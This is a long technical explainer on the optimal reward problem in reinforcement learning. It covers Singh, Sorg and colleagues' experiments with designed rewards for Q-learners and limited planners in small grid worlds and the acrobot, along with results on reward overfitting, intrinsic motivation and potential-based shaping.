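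The search covered 3,240 rewards that depended only on hunger and thirst. Under the best one, the agent receives −0.05 for a step spent hungry and thirsty, and −0.01 for a step spent hungry but not thirsty. The difference of 0.04 is a penalty for thirst. Every reward that beat the best objective reward included such a penalty, and performance peaked when it was 0.04. When the penalty was too large, the agent drank a great deal and ate too seldom.

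The best reward thus encodes that water is useful, which is true in every version of the grid, but not where the water is. Each agent learned the location itself, and its Q-values came to direct it back and forth between the food and water in its own grid.

### Boxes

The other experiment of 2009 replaced the food and water with two boxes, placed in two of the four corners. Each agent lives in one of the six possible arrangements. A closed box always contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step and then fully open, and the food escapes. The agent therefore has to eat on the step right after it opens the box. An open box closes with a probability of 0.1 per step, which refills it. Each meal adds 1 to fitness and leaves the agent satiated for one step. At all other times the agent is hungry.

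The agent is a Q-learner that observes its location, its hunger, the status of both boxes and whether there is food on its square. It can see the boxes from anywhere in the grid, so each observation contains all the information it needs. With unlimited time it would therefore learn the best behaviour from the objective reward alone, but it is limited mainly by its short lifetime.

The candidate rewards depended on hunger and the status of the boxes, but not on the agent's location. Seven combinations of hunger and box status can occur, and Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 ways of assigning them numbers between −1 and 1, averaging the results of each over 200 sampled environments. Each agent lived for 10,000 steps, so the search took 108 billion simulated steps for each setting of the learning rate and the exploration rate. They did not try to search efficiently, since they wanted to see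 what kind of reward would perform best.

They ran the experiment under two conditions. In the constant condition, the boxes contained food throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the step condition, the agent lived for 20,000 steps, but there was no food during the first half, so the agent could not raise its fitness directly in that time and could only prepare for the second half.

| Situation | Best reward, constant | Best objective reward, constant | Best reward, step | Best objective reward, step |
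|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiated, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Satiated, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, other open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box open, other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
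| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

Eating earns the highest reward in every column, but the best reward functions also favour opening a box. In the constant condition, a hungry agent receives 0.1 or 0.2 when a box is half-open and a negative reward in every other hungry state. In the step condition, it receives −0.01 when a box is half-open and −0.05 on every other hungry step, so opening a box is still its best option.

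Rewarding the agent for opening boxes helps because it must open a box to eat in every environment. The benefit is clearest in the step condition, where no food appears for the first 10,000 steps. During that time the objective reward is −0.01 per step whatever the agent does, so the agent has no reason to prefer the boxes to an empty corner. An agent with the best reward spends those steps learning to reach and open its boxes. When food appears, it immediately eats at nearly its full rate, and its fitness grows almost linearly from then on. The agent with the objective reward eats slowly at first and speeds up only as it learns that opening boxes leads to food.

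The best reward also makes eating worth more when both boxes are open, which encourages the agent to use both. Agents with this reward ran back and forth between the boxes, while agents with the objective reward mostly waited near one box for it to close and then opened it again. An open box takes an average of ten steps to close, longer than the average walk to the other box, so alternating is usually better than waiting. Singh and colleagues chose the closing probability to favor alternating, so the difference between the agents was partly a result of the experiment's design.

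As with thirst, a stronger incentive was not always better. With some of the 54,000 rewards, agents kept both boxes open more of the time than they did with the best reward, but did not take the time to eat after opening a box. The deep planner in the corridor showed a more extreme form of this behavior.

Potential-based shaping would have been of limited use in the step condition. Singh and colleagues cite Wiewiora's 2003 result that, for a Q-learner, adding such shaping is equivalent to starting with different values in the table. Learning gradually erases those starting values, so a shaping bonus for opening boxes would have helped only if its influence had lasted through 10,000 steps without eating.

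### Choosing a fair rival

The strength of these results depends on which reward the best one is compared with. In Boxes, the only objective is for the agent to eat. A designer could express this with a reward of c when the agent is satiated and any lower reward d when it is hungry. In a life without a fixed end, all such pairs favour the same policy, as with a fixed aspiration level. The obvious choice is d = 0, which Singh and colleagues call the simple fitness-based reward.

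The choice of d still matters, because it affects how a Q-learner explores. The agents in these experiments began with random table entries between −0.001 and 0.001. Suppose the highest entry for some square is 0.0008, for walking into a wall, and the next highest is 0.0004. With d = 0 and a learning rate of 0.1, each bump into the wall multiplies the first entry by 0.999. Apart from occasional random moves, the agent would bump into the wall almost 700 times before it preferred the other action. With d = −0.005, a single bump lowers the first entry to about 0.0003, so the agent switches to the other action.

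A small penalty for each step the agent spends hungry therefore makes its starting values optimistic by comparison, which encourages exploration just as the aspiration level did in the simulations of Dubey and colleagues.

The simple reward can't produce this effect, and it did very poorly in Hungry-Thirsty and much worse than the best reward in Boxes. That gap reflects both better exploration and a reward for something other than eating. A fairer comparison is with the best objective reward, which the experimenters found by searching over c and d as well. It has the benefit of optimism but distinguishes only between satiated and hungry. It still fell short of the best reward in both worlds, and this shortfall shows what the agent gains from treating hungry situations differently according to the boxes or its thirst. Singh and colleagues also used the best learning rate and exploration rate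 for each candidate reward, chosen from a coarse grid, so the best reward's advantage was not merely due to learner settings that favoured it.

### Fish-or-Bait

In Boxes, the winning rewards still gave the most for eating, like the designer's own reward. Sorg constructed a world, Fish-or-Bait, in which the optimal reward contradicts the designer's preferences. A worm is worth 0.04 to the designer and a fish is worth 1, but the agent can catch a fish only by using a worm as bait. Worms are in the top right corner of a six-by-six grid and fish are in the bottom right, and neither runs out. The agent can move, pick up a worm, or eat, and it can carry only one worm at a time.

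Sorg varied the length of the agent's life from 1,000 to 50,000 steps, in increments of 1,000, and searched for the best reward for each length. Each candidate reward assigned one number to having just eaten a fish, one to having just eaten a worm and one to having eaten nothing. Each number could take 39 values between −1 and 1, giving 59,319 combinations. For a fair comparison, Sorg also used the objective reward with a constant c added to all three numbers, and chose the best c for each length of life. Adding the constant allows optimistic starting values without changing which lives the designer would prefer.

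| Length of life in steps | Optimal reward for a worm | Optimal reward for a fish | Main food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 12,000 | slightly positive | zero | worms |
| 12,000 to 25,000 | strongly positive | strongly negative | worms |
| 26,000 to 50,000 | strongly negative | strongly positive | fish |

Learning to fish takes about 12,000 steps. In a shorter life, the agent would never catch enough fish for their reward to matter, so the search left that reward at zero. In a life of 12,000 to 25,000 steps, the agent has time to learn to fish but too little time afterwards to make up for the worms it missed while learning. If fish carried a positive reward, an agent that happened to catch one might start learning to fish anyway. The optimal reward function prevents this by giving fish a negative reward, although the designer values one fish as much as 25 worms.

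From 26,000 steps onwards, the signs are reversed. Fishing is now worthwhile, and the main danger is that the agent eats its bait on the way, so eating worms gets a strongly negative reward. The agent with the best objective reward switches to fishing only at about 40,000 steps, when the best constant c becomes low enough to make the reward for eating a worm slightly negative. This makes the agent less inclined to try worms early in life.

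The reversed preference gained the designer little. In lives of up to 25,000 steps, the optimal reward beat the best objective reward at every length, but only by a small amount, because both agents ate worms. Any reward that kept the agent away from the fish would probably have done about as well. The large gains came in longer lives, where the gap widened from 26,000 steps and stayed at about 450 from 40,000 onwards.

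Sorg also gave one agent the reward tuned for 25,000 steps and another the reward tuned for 26,000, and followed both through a longer life. The first agent soon settled by the worms and collected 0.04 per step for the rest of its life. The second earned little for about 12,000 steps, then began to fish, and overtook the first at around 26,000 steps. To catch up in 14,000 steps, it must have earned roughly 0.074 per step, or one fish every 13 or 14 steps. At these rates, a life of 50,000 steps would bring about 2,000 from worms and about 2,800 from fishing. An agent with the reward that was optimal for 25,000 steps would therefore miss more than a quarter of the designer's possible return if it lived twice as long.

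The same rate helps to explain the constant gap of 450 in long lives. An agent earns that much in about 6,000 steps of fishing, so the agent with the objective reward probably ends up fishing just as well as the other one but starts about 6,000 steps later. Here the better reward makes up for a short life by saving learning time.

The switching point depends on the agent as well as its lifespan. In the main experiment, the agent took a random action 10 per cent of the time. When Sorg raised this exploration rate, the switch to fishing came later. Eating is one of six actions, so with 10 per cent random actions, an agent that carries its bait for six steps has about a 10 per cent chance of eating it by accident. With 50 per cent random actions, the chance is about 41 per cent. Fishing then takes longer to learn, and the optimal reward keeps the agent eating worms for longer.

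### A reward for one particular agent

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues returned to Hungry-Thirsty to test how much an optimal reward depends on the agent. They split the task into 200-step episodes and compared 5,196 rewards. They then varied the learner, using discount factors of 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5, learning rates of 0.05 and 0.25, and several deep-learning algorithms in place of the Q-table. Some rewards that were among the best with one learner performed poorly with another, and the rankings of rewards by performance were largely uncorrelated across these variations.

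Booth and colleagues call a reward overfit when it does better than some alternative for one learner but worse across a wider range of learners. The 2009 definition gives reason to expect this, because r∗ is optimal for a given agent A and need not suit any other. The extent of the overfitting is surprising. Changing only the learning rate or the discount factor can make a good reward a bad one, so a designer who adjusts the agent may have to search for its reward again. Booth and colleagues also define a reward that is optimal on average over a range of learners. This would be safer for a designer who expects to change the agent later, but it would give up some performance with any single learner.

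A person usually does the outer search by hand. Of 24 experts whom Booth and colleagues surveyed, 92 per cent had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) revisits the question of where rewards come from and concludes that they still come from humans, even in celebrated systems that play Go and the video game Dota.

People also do this search rather badly. When Booth and colleagues asked 30 experts to train an agent for Hungry-Thirsty, 68 per cent overfitted their reward to their choice of algorithm or settings, and 53 per cent wrote a reward whose optimal behaviour was not the task they intended. The optimal reward problem allows such a mismatch, and Sorg's agent did better with a reward that made fish unpleasant. But Sorg had measured how that reward affected the designer's objective, whereas the experts had not meant to change the task.

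### Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation

The experiments of 2009 and 2010 were also meant to help explain intrinsic motivation, in which someone does an activity because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself. Psychologists contrast this with extrinsic motivation, in which someone acts for a specific rewarding outcome. The term "intrinsic motivation" goes back to Harlow, who observed in 1950 that rhesus monkeys would work on mechanical puzzles for hours without any external reward. Programmers had since written many artificial versions of curiosity, but it remained unclear what made a reward intrinsic.

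Barto and colleagues reject the idea that extrinsic rewards come from outside the agent and intrinsic ones from inside, because the brain generates all reward signals. Most of these signals also depend on conditions both inside and outside the agent. The pleasure of food depends on hunger as well as the food, and curiosity depends on an outside event as well as the individual's ability to predict it.

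Another possibility is that intrinsic rewards are learned. In Hull's drive theory of the 1940s, behaviour is rewarding if it reduces a bodily need such as hunger, and anything that regularly precedes such relief becomes rewarding by association. A monkey might then enjoy puzzles because handling objects had once led to food. Singh and colleagues review evidence against this. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have formed many such associations. Learned rewards lose their power if the original reward stops following them, but the chance to explore remains rewarding without any such reward. Hungry rats sometimes prefer exploring a new space to eating, and rats will cross an electrified grid to reach one. The urge to explore therefore appears to be inborn, like hunger.

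If intrinsic and extrinsic rewards are both inborn, they may differ only in degree. Singh and colleagues place them on a continuum according to how directly the rewarded behaviour contributes to evolutionary success. Sex contributes more directly than childhood play, though neither is reproductive success itself. In the Boxes experiment, eating contributes much more directly to fitness than opening boxes during the half of a life without food. The same search assigned a reward value to both behaviours, without labelling either one intrinsic.

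This makes a common origin plausible, but the experiments hardly test it. The candidate rewards were arbitrary numbers attached to situations, so the search could not have produced a sharp boundary between two kinds of motivation, even if animals have one.

The continuum also doesn't quite match how psychologists use "intrinsic" and "extrinsic". Singh and colleagues describe the reward for water in Hungry-Thirsty as extrinsic and the reward for opening boxes as intrinsic. Yet in the constant condition, opening a box comes one step before a meal, while the thirsty agent must drink in one corner and then walk to another to eat. Judged by distance from fitness, drinking should be the more intrinsic of the two. Opening a box probably seems intrinsic because it resembles play, and drinking seems extrinsic because it satisfies a bodily need.

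Psychologists also classify a motive by what the individual wants at the time, regardless of the motive's evolutionary history. An agent in Boxes is rewarded when a box is half-open, which is a specific outcome of its action, so by their definition it could count as extrinsically motivated. The continuum also leaves out working for money, a standard case of extrinsic motivation, because it covers only inborn rewards and the value of money is learned.

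The evolutionary account is more convincing as an explanation of where these motives come from. It offers a reason why curiosity, surprise and the taste for novelty depend so heavily on what an individual already knows or has recently done. An evolved reward can rely only on what stays the same across environments, and the individual's memory and learning machinery are among the most constant of these things. In the 2010 foraging experiment, for instance, the best reward favoured actions the agent had not taken recently, which it could recognise wherever the food was.

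## Tests of whether reward can make up for a limit, 2010

The agents in Boxes, Hungry-Thirsty and Fish-or-Bait were limited mainly by lives too short for all they had to learn. Sorg and colleagues asked whether a different reward also helps an agent that has plenty of time but plans too few steps ahead, lacks memory or relies on a wrong model. They ran four experiments with foraging birds and one with the acrobot. They claimed that a well-chosen reward can recover part of the performance lost to a limit, and that the right choice depends on the limit.

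### The performance gap

To make the claim exact, Sorg and colleagues divide an agent's design into its reward function and everything else, which they call θ and which includes the planning depth, learning rate, form of the model and choice of algorithm. A designer with limited computing power can choose θ only from a restricted set. Without that restriction, the designer could pick any rule that turns histories into actions.

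Combining the two choices gives the table of agents below, which follows the simpler layout in Sorg's thesis. The scores come from the corridor in the opening example, for a designer who can use a planning depth of at most 2.

| | Best design within the limit | Best design without the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Objective reward | 1 | 10 |
| Best reward from the candidate set | 10 | 10 |

The performance gap is the difference between the two scores in the top row, here 9. It is what the limit costs a designer who gives the agent the objective reward. Mitigation occurs when the bounded agent with the designed reward scores strictly more than the bounded agent with the objective reward. The share of the gap that the reward closes is

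share = (designed − objective) / (unbounded − objective),

where the objective reward measures all three scores. In the corridor the share is 100 per cent. Sorg and colleagues do not calculate it for their own experiments, but three of them report the numbers it requires.

The two rows tie in the right-hand column because an unbounded agent already earns as much as possible with the objective reward. Reward design therefore helps less as designers become able to build better agents.

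The best setting of θ is usually too hard to find, so the experiments mostly compare one fixed agent under two rewards. Sorg argues that this is enough to demonstrate the effect in principle, because a single setting is also a restricted set. But a designer who can't deepen the planning may still improve the agent in some other way, and fixing the agent rules that out. The experiments on planning depth and the acrobot vary a setting, so they provide more evidence on this point.

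The framework is related to an older proposal. In 1995, Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, objected that artificial intelligence had taken perfect rationality as its standard. A perfectly rational agent follows the function from observations to actions that has the highest expected utility:

f∗ = arg max V(f, **E**), over all functions f,

where **E** is a set of environments and V is the average utility over them. In any interesting environment, no computer can work out such an action before the next observation arrives. A chess program that searches every line to the end finds the best move for the position and loses on time. Russell and Subramanian therefore proposed to optimise over the programs that a given machine M can run:

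l∗ = arg max V(l, M, **E**), over all programs l for M.

An agent is bounded-optimal if its program earns the highest expected reward possible given the agent's computational limits and its environment. Suppose that one procedure for sorting a letter takes five seconds and has an expected reward of 0.5, while another takes seven seconds and has an expected reward of 0.7. If the next letter arrives after six seconds, the bounded-optimal program uses the first procedure, because the second would be cut short and achieve nothing.

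The utility function in this definition belongs to the designer. Russell and Subramanian note that a program may contain a representation of it but doesn't have to, so a program could pursue some other reward. Sorg treats the optimal reward problem as a restricted form of the same search, covering only agents that try to maximise a reward. The best of these agents can't outperform the bounded-optimal program. Sorg accepts the restriction because a reward lets the designer specify a goal and leave the details to the agent's planning. A reward may also carry over to a new environment, since the agent plans afresh there.

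### Planning depth

The first experiment uses the bird in the grid of three dead-end corridors, each three squares long and connected only along the left side. The bird can see the worm. When it eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The designer's reward is 1 for each worm.

A bird that always took the shortest route would need an average of 6⅓ steps per worm, or about 0.158 worms per step. With a planning depth below 8, the bird's plan sometimes doesn't reach a worm, and the bird then moves at random until it comes close enough to one.

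Sorg and colleagues wanted to replace this random walk with a systematic search. They gave the bird an inverse-recency reward:

R(s, a) = β₁ φ(s) + β₂ (1 − 1/c(s, a)).

Here φ(s) is 1 if the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and c(s, a) is the number of steps since the bird last took action a in state s. The bonus is 0 for an action last taken one step ago, 0.5 for two steps ago and 0.9 for ten. Sorg recounts that Richard Sutton used a similar bonus in 1990 for an agent in a changing world. The agent used a model in which the world stayed the same, and the bonus made the agent keep checking whether the world had changed.

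An inverse-recency bonus shrinks as soon as the bird collects it, unlike the bonus that trapped the deep planners in the corridor example. The bird treats all the bonuses as fixed while it plans, so it may plan to collect the same one several times. But it replans after every step, and by then the bonus for the action it just took has fallen.

For each planning depth from 0 to 9, Sorg and colleagues searched separately for the best values of β₁ and β₂. Multiplying both by the same positive number doesn't change the bird's choices, so they only had to search over their ratio and signs. They scored candidates over 10,000 steps, then measured the best pair over 200,000 steps, averaging 200 trials.

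At depth 0, the best reward made no difference, because a bird that doesn't plan never uses its reward. It also gave no improvement from depth 8 onward, because the objective reward already led to the best behaviour. In between, it helped a good deal. In some cases, a bird with the best reward did at least as well as a bird that used the objective reward and planned two steps deeper. With five actions, a planner that follows every branch has to consider 25 times as many action sequences to plan two steps deeper. This comparison doesn't include the computation used to find the best reward.

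Sorg and colleagues expect the same pattern with other limits. A nearly unbounded agent has little to gain from a new reward, and a very weak agent can't use one.

The bird with the objective reward is a somewhat weak baseline because it breaks ties at random. A designer could keep the objective reward and have the bird break ties in favour of the action it has used least recently. Such a bird would search systematically when its plan contained no worm and head straight for the worm otherwise. Sorg and colleagues didn't test this rule. Their results clearly show that systematic search does better than random search, but a tie-breaking rule might have produced much of that gain without changing the reward.

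### A worm that the bird cannot see

In the second experiment, the bird plans without limit but sees the worm only when they are on the same square. An ideal bird would remember which corridor ends it had checked since its last meal and would need an average of 8⅔ steps per worm, or 0.1154 worms per step. The belief-state agent that Sorg and colleagues used as their unbounded reference reached 0.1153.

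The bounded bird treats its latest observation as the complete state of its environment. With the objective reward, it ate 0.0000086 worms per step, or fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps. A bird that moved at random ate 0.0060 per step, about 700 times as many.

The planner does so badly because, after the bird's first meal, its model always assigns some probability to finding food again at the end of the same corridor. Singh and colleagues say that the model "hallucinates" food. No worm actually appears there until the bird has eaten somewhere else. Each failure lowers the estimated probability but never brings it to zero. Because the model also assumes that an untried action changes nothing, the bird keeps going back to where it once ate instead of trying something new.

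With the best inverse-recency reward, the bird ate 0.0745 worms per step, which closes about 65 per cent of the gap. The coefficients were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for the bonus. An action the bird last took only two steps ago therefore earns 0.49, more than three times the reward for a worm. Sorg explains that the bonus must be large enough to outweigh the model's false predictions of food as well as encourage exploration. The bird searches the corridors persistently and eats the worms it finds.

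Potential-based shaping could not have freed this bird, because the policy it leaves unchanged is the one that gets the bird stuck.

Singh and colleagues' journal paper reports the same set-up with lives of 10,000 steps. The bird ate 408.70 worms per life with the best reward, 60.51 when it moved at random and 1.086 with the objective reward. Only the random bird's rate per step matches the conference paper. The objective-reward rates differ because a bird that eats once and then gets stuck has a lower rate over 200,000 steps than over 10,000. With the best reward, the bird ate 0.041 worms per step in the short lives and 0.0745 in the long ones. Slow learning early in life might explain that, though a factor of almost two is a lot for such a small grid. The journal paper has no result for an unbounded agent, so its figures don't show what share of the gap the best reward closes.

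### Reward or memory?

Since the bird with the objective reward did worse than a random one, some of the 65 per cent may come from repairing a planner that never explores. Singh and colleagues included the random bird for this reason. It explores all its life but without any system, and the bird with the best reward still ate almost seven times as many worms in their experiment. Measuring the gap from the random bird's score also changes little. With the conference paper's numbers, the share becomes

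(0.0745 − 0.0060) / (0.1153 − 0.0060) = 63 per cent.

Still, a bird that moves at random forages poorly for other reasons, because it bumps into walls and often walks off without eating the worm under its feet. A fairer comparison would be a bird that plans with the objective reward but sometimes moves at random, as the Q-learners in Boxes did. If Sorg and colleagues had tuned how often such a bird moved at random, its score would measure how much any kind of exploration can achieve here.

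A more serious objection is that the designed reward gives the bird a memory that the objective reward doesn't. The inverse-recency bonus requires a record of when the bird last took each action in each situation. In this grid 15 different observations can occur, with five actions each, so the record has 75 entries. They are enough to work out which corridor ends the bird has visited since its last meal, which is exactly the information the planner lacks.

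The bird needs some memory to search these corridors systematically, and a new reward alone did not make up for the lack of it. If the reward depended only on the current observation and action, the bird would always make the same move from the same square once its model had settled. The corridors contain no closed loop, so it would end up standing still or stepping back and forth between two neighbouring squares. It could not keep checking more than one corridor end unless exact ties between actions made it choose at random.

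The reward is better understood as a way of passing information from the record to the planner, which still has to work with only 15 observations. The alternative is to add the memory to the planner's state. In this grid the bird only needs to know which ends may still hold the worm, and there are seven possibilities, so the number of states would grow at most sevenfold. The belief-state agent does roughly this with the objective reward, and it ate one and a half times as much as the bird with the inverse-recency reward. Here, memory works better in the state than in the reward, and the larger state space is still small enough to plan with. In a large task, there may be far too many belief states to plan with, and a bonus could be the only practical option.

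Two further controls would help to separate the contributions of reward and memory:

- A bird with the objective reward could use the same record of 75 times to choose its exploratory moves, always trying the action it has neglected longest. If it also ate about 0.0745 worms per step, the memory would deserve the credit, and the reward would be just one way to use it.
- A bird with the objective reward could have part of the record in its planning state and learn its model by simple counting, as the bounded bird does. The belief-state agent also learned a different kind of model, so its score reflects more than added memory.

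Singh and colleagues divide an animal or robot into a learner and an "internal environment", which contains the body and the machinery that produces reward signals. They place the record in the internal environment, so they do not treat it as an addition to the agent. This makes the record a legitimate part of a reward function, but the machine as a whole still needs the memory to store it.

Sorg acknowledges that the thesis did not count the memory and computation used by the reward function, although the reward function usually runs on the same machine as the agent. Sorg also notes that a designer could in principle move all of the agent's computation into the reward. For example, a reward of 0 for the right action and −1 for every other action makes a planner of depth 1 behave perfectly, but computing that reward requires already knowing the right action. A comparison between two rewards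 is therefore fair only if both versions of the agent have the same total resources. The memory experiment doesn't meet this condition, although 75 numbers take up little memory.

### Places the model gets wrong

In the third and fourth experiments, the bird can see the worm and plan without limit, but its model is wrong in one part of the grid. The worm alternates between two places, and one move in ten fails at random. To keep the model small, the bird predicts its next location, the worm's next location and its own hunger separately, using only a few facts about the current state for each.

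The Dark Room world has an unlit two-square room in its centre, where the bird's location sensor gives the same reading on both squares. Where the bird comes out depends on which square it is on, but its model can only record how often it has come out in each place. With the objective reward, the bird repeatedly enters and leaves on the same side, because its model gives it some chance of coming out on the other. In the Windy World, described earlier, the bird keeps trying to push past the fan.

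Sorg and colleagues added a penalty for being where the model predicts badly. For each outcome the model can predict, the bird keeps a running average μ of recent errors:

μ ← μ + 0.1 (δ − μ).

If the outcome occurs, the error δ is 1 minus the model's predicted probability for it. Otherwise, δ is the negative of that probability. The penalty is proportional to the square of μ, averaged over the three predictions for location, worm and hunger.

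This measure can distinguish a wrong model from a random world. Suppose an ordinary move succeeds nine times out of ten and the model has learned this. Nine errors of 0.1 and one of −0.9 cancel, so μ stays close to zero. Now suppose the model gives equal probability to the two sides of the Dark Room. As long as the bird stays on one side, it always comes out on that side, so each error is 0.5 with the same sign. If the model doesn't change, μ reaches about 0.33 after ten exits.

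A bird that avoids whatever it can't predict would avoid everything at the start of its life, when it can't predict anything. The reward therefore also includes a small bonus for actions the bird has seldom tried, proportional to 1/(n + 1) after n tries. Unlike the inverse-recency bonus, this one fades permanently as the bird gains experience.

In the Dark Room, the best coefficients were 0.267 for eating, −0.963 for model error and 0.047 for rarely tried actions. Despite its large coefficient, the error penalty is only about 0.034, an eighth of the reward for a worm, when μ is 0.33 for one of the three predictions and zero for the others. This was enough to make the bird take the longer route around the room.

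| Worms eaten per step | Missing memory | Dark Room | Windy World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 0.0060 | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
| Objective reward | 0.0000086 | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best designed reward | 0.0745 | 0.0895 | 0.0806 |
| Reference agent | 0.1153 | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |
| Share of the gap closed | 65% | 99% | 96% |

The two high shares in the last two columns are measured against the best agent that takes the long way round. This agent is a reasonable stand-in for an unbounded agent in the Windy World, where walking round the fan is quicker than fighting the wind. In the Dark Room, however, an agent that kept track of its position could probably go straight through. Sorg acknowledges this and calls the reference a lower bound on what an unbounded agent would achieve. The true share in the Dark Room is therefore likely to be below 99 per cent, but the size of the difference is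 unknown without a belief-state agent for comparison.

The designed rewards also made the bird more reliable. Each score is an average over 200 trials, and the reported margin of error was about 30 times as large with the objective reward as with the designed rewards in the Dark Room, and about 20 times as large in the Windy World. With the objective reward, a bird's score evidently depended much more on luck.

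Sorg and colleagues then tested each world's reward in the other world. With the reward tuned for the Windy World, the bird got 0.0896 worms per step in the Dark Room, as good as with the Dark Room's own reward. With the reward tuned for the Dark Room, it got 0.0782 in the Windy World, which closed 91 per cent of the gap. A third reward, with coefficients rounded to 0.25, −1 and 0.05, did well in both worlds.

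The exchange is encouraging, but it isn't a demanding test, because the two searches had arrived at nearly the same coefficients and both worlds have a detour around a single troublesome spot. If the only way to the food led through the dark room, a penalty for model error would discourage the bird from taking it. Sorg and colleagues call the result small and preliminary. The result is consistent with Booth and colleagues' finding in Hungry-Thirsty that changing the learner often spoiled a good reward, since the exchange changed only the world. A reward that corrects one agent's weakness should carry over wherever that weakness matters.

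In the Windy World, the designer could also have corrected the model. Making the prediction of the bird's location depend on the worm's location would only double the size of one table, because the worm has only two possible locations. But the designer would have to know which assumption is false. The error penalty doesn't require that knowledge, and the bird finds the bad spot by itself. This is a better argument for designed rewards than the high percentages, because designers of real systems seldom know in advance where a model will fail.

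### Acrobot

Sorg and colleagues built all four bird worlds with limits chosen to cause problems for the agent. For the fifth experiment, they used the acrobot, a task from a standard textbook. The agent is a Q-learner that sums estimates from 48 overlapping grids, with k bins for each angle and velocity. Its score is the total number of steps it takes to complete the task 50 times, so learning speed affects the score, unlike in the bird experiments.

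The objective reward was −1 per step. The candidate rewards had the form β₁ + β₂h, where h is the height of the tip, ranging from −1 when the arm hangs straight down to 1 when it points straight up. The task ends when h passes 0.5. The best reward was roughly −0.1 + h at every resolution. It reduced total steps at every value of k except 2, where the grids were too coarse for the agent to use the height.

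This experiment comes closest to comparing a new reward with other improvements to the agent. Sorg and colleagues found that, for many starting numbers of bins, changing the reward could help more than changing that number. But they varied no other agent setting, including the learning rate. They also tested no unbounded agent, so the experiment doesn't show what share of the gap between limited and unbounded agents a new reward closes.

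A designer can use recency or model error as a reward feature without knowing anything about the task, but using the height of the tip requires knowing that a higher tip is closer to the goal. The objective reward doesn't include this information. Sorg and colleagues point out that Weaver and Tao had already used a height-based reward for the acrobot in 2001. The feature is therefore a conventional choice, but it still gives one agent information that the other lacks. A fairer comparison would give the same knowledge to an agent with the objective reward, for example by using height as the potential in potential-based shaping.

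Such a comparison would also avoid a risk in the reward, −0.1 + h, which is positive at heights between 0.1 and 0.5, before the task is over. Sorg and colleagues used a discount factor of 1, so an agent able to hold its tip in that range would earn more reward the longer it delayed finishing, as the deep planners did by shuttling back and forth in the corridor.

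## What has been proved about rewards for bounded agents

Sorg and colleagues found rewards that helped particular agents in small worlds. A proof would also have to cover agents and worlds that nobody has simulated, which is difficult because a limited agent's behaviour depends on the mistakes it makes. The most general results are almost true by definition, and the more informative ones apply to only one kind of agent or one kind of reward.

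### An optimal reward is never worse

The optimal reward R∗ is the candidate with the highest expected objective return. If the objective reward Rᴼ is one of the candidates, then

𝔼[U(h)] with R∗ ≥ 𝔼[U(h)] with Rᴼ.

The proof is that the largest value in a set is at least as large as any other. Sorg points out that this holds even if the agent adds up its rewards differently from the designer, for example by discounting them. But the inequality need not be strict. In the corridor, the planner that looks three steps ahead earns 10 with the objective reward, and no candidate can improve on that.

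In practice, a designer has to estimate each candidate's return from a limited number of simulated lives, so the candidate they select, the one with the highest estimate, may not be the best. Suppose every estimate is within ε of the true value. The selected candidate's true return is then at most ε below its estimate. That estimate is at least as high as the objective reward's, which is at most ε below the objective reward's true return. The selected candidate can therefore be worse than the objective reward by at most 2ε.

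A large search makes it likely that some estimates are far too high. If all 54,000 candidates in the Boxes experiment were equally good, and their estimation errors were independent and normally distributed, the highest estimate would on average exceed the true value by more than four standard errors. Scoring the top candidate again in fresh simulations removes this bias, and Sorg and colleagues did so in their foraging-bird experiment. A cautious designer would also keep the objective reward unless the top candidate beat it again in the fresh simulations.

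### An unbounded agent gains nothing

The 2010 conference paper states this second result as a conjecture and appears to name the wrong pair of agents. Sorg and colleagues label six agents A to F and conjecture that E and F perform equally well. E is the best agent a designer can build within the limits when the designer can also choose the reward, and F is the best such agent without limits. If E and F always performed equally well, a designed reward would always close the whole performance gap. The bird without memory is a counterexample if its design is the only one allowed, since it performed much worse than the unbounded agent even with its best reward.

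Their reason for the conjecture is that an unbounded agent can already maximise the objective return. This reason applies to the comparison between C and F, the unbounded agents with the objective reward and the best reward, respectively. Sorg's thesis makes this comparison and gives the argument. A designer without limits can choose any rule that turns histories into action probabilities, including the rule with the highest expected objective return. An agent with some other reward also follows one of these rules, so its expected objective return can't be higher.

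To count as "unbounded" here, an agent needs more than unlimited computation. Suppose an agent in the corridor has a correct model and plans without limit, but uses a discount factor of 0.3. From S, the reward of 10 is worth only 0.3 × 0.3 × 10 = 0.9, so the agent takes the reward of 1. A bonus of 0.2 for leaving S would lead it to collect the 10 instead. A designed reward can still help this agent because its discount factor doesn't match the designer's measure of success.

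The converse is also false: as the bird with planning depth 0 showed, being bounded doesn't guarantee a benefit.

### Shaping that preserves the optimal policy

Ng, Harada and Russell proved a more useful result in 1999, in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*. They wanted to give learners extra guidance without creating loops like the one that sent the simulated bicycle in circles. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to each state. For a move from s to s′, the agent then receives the extra reward

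F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a run of N steps, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel. The first step adds γΦ(s₁), and the second step, discounted by γ, subtracts the same amount. What remains of the discounted sum is

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

In a task that never ends, the first term shrinks to zero as N grows, provided γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Shaping then changes the value of every course of action from s₀ by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the best action stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra reward for moving between states that does not have this form changes the optimal policy in some environment.

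In a task that ends, the final state should have a potential of 0. If the corridor's programmer gave the state reached by "take" a potential of 10, that action would be worth 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9 in S, more than the 9.801 for walking to the end.

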